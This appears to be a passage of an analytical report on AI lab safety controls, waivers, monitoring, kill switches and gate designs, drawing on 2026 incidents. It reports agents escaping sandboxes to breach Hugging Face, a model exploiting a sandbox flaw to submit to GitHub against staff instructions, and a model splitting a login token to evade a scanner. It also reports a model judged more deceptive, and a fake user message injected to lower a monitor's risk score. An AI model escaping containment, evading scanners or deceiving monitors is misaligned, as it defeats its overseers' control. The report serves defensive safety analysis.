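The result also shows why a substitute measure that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next. Suppose a tester plans 100 runs of this kind and has a monitor that stops 90% of unsanctioned attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol would attempt about six attacks, and on average 0.6 would get past the monitor. Astra would attempt about 29, and about three would get past. The monitor would have to stop about 98% of Astra's attacks to bring that average down to 0.6.

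Both percentages come from runs without the classifiers, so they can't show how much protection the classifiers would have provided. They also can't show how well any substitute would work on the real internet. A human maintainer might reject the malicious code, as happened in July, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real network was a simulation, so a model could also mistake a simulation for a real network.

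A test to inform a waiver would run the same model on the same tasks in three set-ups: with all the normal controls, without the waived control, and with the proposed substitute in its place. The difference between the first and third results would show how much protection would be lost under the waiver. OpenAI's experiment with its product prompt came closest, but it measured the benefit of keeping a safeguard rather than the effect of replacing one.

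The real incidents show that particular substitutes can fail, but not how often substitutes fail in general, because developers rarely publish accounts of tests that went as planned. Anthropic's review, which found six harmful runs out of 141,006, is an exception. But that rate, about one in 23,500, combines many different tests and would not apply to a new model with an open connection.

### Waiver, scope gap or misconfiguration

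A decision counts as a waiver only if a rule required the control. OpenAI writes that research workloads "often do not include the production safeguards" that its customers' products have. This suggests that the rule requiring classifiers did not cover research tests, in which case nobody needed a waiver to run ExploitGym without them. The same is probably true of Anthropic's tests. If either company had an internal rule that covered tests, someone should have approved an exception, but neither company's account names an approver or an end date.

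| Case | Missing classifiers | Internet access | What the public record does not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably a scope gap | Neither a waiver nor a misconfiguration; agents defeated a control that was in force | Who had the authority to stop the run on 27 June, and who approved the restart on 7 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Probably a scope gap | Misconfiguration | Which company was responsible for checking the connection |
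| AISI's 122 runs | Closest to a waiver, since the developers let a trusted partner disable their control | Probably a scope gap; AISI allowed access by default in its cyber tests | The terms and length of the developers' permission, and who at AISI accepted the risk of internet access |
| AISI's simulated tests of Astra | Closest to a waiver, for the same reason | None to the real targets, which AISI simulated | The terms and length of the developer's permission |

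AISI's internet access is the hardest case to classify, but the evidence fits a scope gap better than a waiver. AISI describes internet access as its standard practice in cyber testing and says that staff will now have to justify it each time. However, the institute already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, so someone may have exempted the cyber tests from an existing rule. In that case, the access was a waiver without an expiry date.

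The advice not to stop OpenAI's test on 27 June is also hard to classify. By then, responders knew that agents were using the store in ways nobody had approved, so letting the run continue meant temporarily accepting a failed control. Under Koch's scheme, this would count as a concession or an acceptance of residual risk, and either would need a written reason and a named person with the authority to decide. OpenAI attributes the advice only to "on-call response staff", so outsiders can't tell whether they had that authority or were giving their opinion without a rule to follow.

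## Stopping first and restoring access case by case

An organisation that lacks a required control can also stop work until it has one. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and again in September. A halted job needs no substitute measure or end date, because nothing runs while the control is missing. The difficult decisions come when work restarts, and OpenAI made them one research job at a time.

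### The halt and the restarts

According to OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face incident for any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a "more limited and secure path" for executing code. Staff then reviewed the workloads (individual research jobs, such as a training run or an evaluation) one by one to decide whether each could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

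OpenAI defined its stronger requirements only over the following weeks. Code written by a model must now run in a better-isolated sandbox. Breaking into one workload or supporting service should no longer be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. In July, agents had got out by attacking a single package store.

The limited path therefore worked as a compensating control, though OpenAI doesn't call it that. It let some jobs run code before the permanent standard existed. OpenAI doesn't say who approved each restart, or whether jobs that restarted early were reviewed again once the stronger requirements were ready.

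A separate halt concerned Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra and would pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was partly following its own 2025 framework, which requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. This fits its August statement to reporters, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

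By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (RL, which trains a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold.

Safety and alignment workloads moved to the new environments first, but they had to meet the same requirements as other work. OpenAI's 2023 framework had exempted safety work from its limit on development. Giving safety work priority is better than exempting it, because a safety test can be as dangerous as any other job. The runs that led to the Hugging Face breach were tests of dangerous abilities.

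When an agent is halted because a control is missing, the developer bears the loss instead of outsiders. In the earlier example of an agent that faces 100 harmful attempts a day, a substitute that stops 90% would let 140 through in two weeks. Halting the agent would let none through, but the developer would lose two weeks of research. A hospital that switched off a diagnostic tool for two weeks would harm its patients, so it might need a waiver where an AI laboratory could wait.

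A developer that pauses mainly risks falling behind competitors. OpenAI says it paused for safety without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic also delayed pre-training, the first and broadest phase of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said it decided this independently of any security incidents, so the delay is weak evidence that it stops work when a control is missing. Its requirement that testers verify a sandbox's configuration before every hacking evaluation is closer to a rule that work stops when a control is missing.

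### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The August rules require monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they require monitoring of every use with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate output. A job that needs 1,000 processor-hours to generate output would need about 200 more for monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high because the percentage excludes the cluster's training work. Even so, a team excused from monitoring would save about a sixth of the job's 1,200 hours, so OpenAI should expect requests for waivers.

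OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour if both periods ran in full.

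This rule moves the burden of proof to those who want to continue a run. Before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, engineers who objected had to prove that it was unsafe to fly. Under the rule, the misuse of the package store that responders recognised on 27 June would have been enough reason to stop the run.

The rule still depends on people following it. eWeek reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process immediately if nobody can clear it in time, but OpenAI itself says the teams "are expected to" pause it. OpenAI doesn't name anyone who may let a run continue past the half-hour. The research team also helps decide whether the alarm is false, although it has the most to lose from a pause.

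### A model that kept trying

OpenAI had stopped and restored one model before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this internal model, which could work on a problem for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The benchmark's public rules called for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted its work on GitHub.

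In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them while its program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what was scanned. A check on single actions can miss this because each step may look acceptable alone.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity, including a command to kill every process the model could reach on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out.

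OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is moderately good evidence that the substitute works, because OpenAI had tested it on the failures that caused the pause. But the model did not necessarily repeat its old behaviour in a replay, so a run without incident could mean that the monitor had nothing to catch.

The arrangement is weakest when someone must decide whether to continue. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. That user usually wants the work finished, and in Koch's grading of reviewers, someone who controls the task under review would not count as independent. A second person should clear at least the alarms about an escape from the sandbox, because a restart can't undo what has already left the sandbox. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly,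 but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

### The replay and the September escape

On 29 October OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in more detail. Small classifiers look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and pass what they flag to a reviewing model. They also pass on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag, in case they miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The reviewing model reads the monitored agent's recent reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can then go through that agent's full history. For sensitive work, a final automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

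OpenAI tested this system on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the teams had used their full half-hour and then stopped the run, it would still have ended more than 29 hours before the breach.

The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after studying the attack, and nobody outside the company has published a validation. A replay also can't show whether staff would have stopped the run. They did not stop it after the alert in June.

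A real escape on 20 September is better evidence. During training, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model had contacted an outside chatbot, and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

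A model may not be stopped quickly even when the alarm is raised quickly. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Fladgate, reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September and that a model ran for over two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. The newsletter does not link this failure to the DNS escape, which happened on the same date. If they were the same event, the model kept running for well over an hour after a person started looking at the alert.

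On 9 November OpenAI announced a central stop switch called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. The delay comes from stored permissions. If Control Room fails, it denies every request.

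The switch works even if the research job doesn't shut itself down. The job's other programs may keep running, but they can't get anything more from the model. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many stops followed false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitor has decided to stop the job.

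### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI requires every research workload in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. This requirement reverses the usual order of a waiver request, because a team must explain why its work is safe before starting, even if no control is missing.

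OpenAI had published its first guidelines for safety cases on 29 September. They cover only RL training, not the internal or public use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommended storing agents' transcripts where nobody can later edit them and setting up an alarm that can pause a run automatically. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

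Six weeks later, running agents in research required an approved case. OpenAI has not published the standard a case must meet, so the review could be demanding or brief. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted that the September proposals would be enough but thought they would be far better than existing practice if fully implemented.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds a safety review between stages. A model starts in research, where it runs in sandboxes. It may then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to the public. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether "the combined protections are sufficient" for what the model can do and reach.

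OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The company hoped to use the same underlying model for further training, so the cancellation only delayed the work.

OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. It doesn't specify which decisions must go to them or who approves a safety case for an ordinary research job.

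Outsiders will see part of this work. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments cover models in training and internal use. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The assessors can question a safety case, but OpenAI has not given them the power to approve or reject one.

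No known published rule covers exceptions to a safety case or a stage review. OpenAI may hardly need one, because it judges the protections together. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once a model has wider access. That is sensible, but it lets a team argue inside the safety case that strong monitoring makes up for a weak sandbox. The case would then be approved as complete without anyone recording a waiver.

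### The missing waiver procedure

No AI developer is known to have published a full waiver procedure that requires compensating controls, a time limit in days and approval by a higher authority. Anthropic's former clause on interim measures came closest, but it set no time limit and didn't require a senior body to approve the measures. Companies of this size may well have internal forms for security exceptions, as GitLab does publicly, but outsiders can't tell whether those forms cover AI models.

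OpenAI's published rules for halting and restarting work supply some of the parts that a waiver record would need.

| Part of a waiver record | What OpenAI has published about halted work |
|---|---|
| Missing control | Stronger isolation of code and networks; wider monitoring |
| Compensating control | A limited path for running code |
| Time limit | None for the limited path |
| Approver | Not named for individual restarts |
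| Ratification | Advisory group may review decisions; board committee oversees |
| Condition for stopping again | A critical alarm that staff can't clear in 30 minutes |

The missing time limit matters less here than in a waiver, because a team whose job is paused has a strong reason to finish the control. It matters more for jobs that resumed on the limited path, because those teams can work again and are no longer under pressure to move to the permanent standard.

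### A gate that records "waived"

Two designs from September 2026 handle unmet requirements more strictly. Koch's scheme allows exceptions but keeps them visible by recording the gate as "waived", never as "pass". The gate opens only if five conditions are all met: the evidence is admissible, the reviewers are independent enough, the approver has valid authority, someone has dealt with each risk, and any exceptions are valid. An expired exception therefore closes the gate, however good the other evidence is.

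Koch also accepts evidence only for what its source is competent to show. A software test showing that a sandbox blocked a connection, for example, doesn't show that a person with authority approved the run. If one test passes and another fails on the same point, the point counts as failed. Just before the work goes ahead, software checks again that the version, the policy and the approval still match, and that nobody has revoked the approval.

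Koch's scheme does not allow anyone to waive the controls on identity, the integrity of the decision record, the record's link to the exact item under review, or the integrity of the gate. These four controls protect the approval process. Network isolation is not one of them, so the gate could record a dangerous run as properly waived. An organisation can add its own non-waivable controls, which the gate reads from a source that the agent under review can't alter. Koch acknowledges that the scheme cannot stop an authorised person from making a fraudulent decision.

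### Gates that nothing can offset

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI agents in high-risk work. An agent may act only if every mandatory gate returns a pass. A failed or unknown result blocks the action, and the agent must then try again, use another component, ask a person, wait or stop. If a required reviewer isn't available in time, the agent waits or stops and never gets automatic approval.

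Zabolotnii contrasts this with a risk score that adds up several warning signs. Suppose a company adds 0.4 to a run's score if network isolation has failed, 0.3 if the monitor is down and 0.3 if nobody has tested the model version, and refuses any run that scores 0.6 or more. A run whose only problem is failed isolation scores 0.4 and goes ahead, because the working monitor and the tested model version in effect compensate for the failure.

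In a test with 174 constructed cases of a coding agent trying to write to a file, a score with published example settings let through 56 of the 63 faults that should have blocked the agent and all 24 that should have gone to a reviewer. But when Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, it matched the gates in every case. If the warning signs are yes-or-no and each can occur alone, the score and the gates agree if and only if the refusal threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. In the example above, a threshold of 0.3 would let any single failure stop the run.

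A harder test used 124 cases written by another company's AI model, which had not seen the gates. The gates and the tuned score each let through 35 of 79 faults, because no detector existed for those 35. Strict gates can only act on problems somebody has thought to check for. All of these cases were synthetic, and Zabolotnii does not claim they establish safety in real use.

Scores are also unreliable if an AI monitor bases them on text that an agent can influence. Zabolotnii cites a research system that halted any action its monitor rated 3 out of 10 or higher for risk. When testers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below the threshold. OpenAI's comparison of transcripts with network logs is a useful defence for sensitive work, because a false claim of permission does not change the logs.

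### Both designs against the case for substitutes

Neither author applied the designs to the incidents of 2026, but the published facts allow a rough test.

| Situation | Koch's gate | Zabolotnii's gates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sandboxes, whose isolation turned out not to exist | No run without evidence of isolation or a valid exception | No run, because isolation is unknown |
| OpenAI's run on 27 June, with agents misusing the package store | Stop, or a named person signs an exception | Stop until someone resolves the failure |
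| OpenAI's restart on 7 July, with an undiscovered flaw in the rebuilt store | Run allowed if the evidence looks sufficient | Run allowed if the checks pass |
| A hacking test with classifiers off on purpose | Run allowed and recorded as "waived" | No run if the classifier is a mandatory gate |

Both designs would have helped with the untested connection and the decision on 27 June. But they might still have missed the second flaw in the package store, for the same reason that 35 faults got past Zabolotnii's gates.

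The hacking test is the strongest argument for compensating controls, because testers have to switch the classifiers off to measure the danger. Koch's design handles this better, but it does not require a substitute control. An organisation would have to add that requirement, or it could keep an accurate record of a run that had no protection.

In Zabolotnii's design, a policy can mark a gate as not applicable if it records the scope and the reason. That would let the hacking test run, but US agencies used reclassification in the same way to avoid their minimum practices. A gate that nobody can waive is of little use if the team that wants to run the job can declare it irrelevant. Someone outside the team should decide before the test which gates apply.

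It is better for a gate to specify the result it must achieve. In the invented case of the repair agent, a gate that requires "no outbound traffic" fails as soon as the agent downloads a package, but either the full block or the proxy can satisfy one that requires "no connection except to approved addresses, shown by a test that day." The substitute then has to meet the requirement by itself, without credit for a good score elsewhere. The payment card industry's customized approach works in much the same way. The company has to write this gate in advance, since otherwise it could easily evade Koch's ban on changing criteria after a failed check.

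Some controls should still not be waived, even with a substitute. A company needs its logs to find out whether the measures that replaced another control worked, and it needs the switch that stops a run to act on a revocation. OpenAI comes close to treating the switch as non-waivable, because its Control Room denies all requests when it fails. According to The Insider, the company also checks continually for models running outside Control Room. A developer could add to Koch's list the approver's identity and a tested way to halt the run, and still allow waivers for filters and network access when there are proven substitutes.
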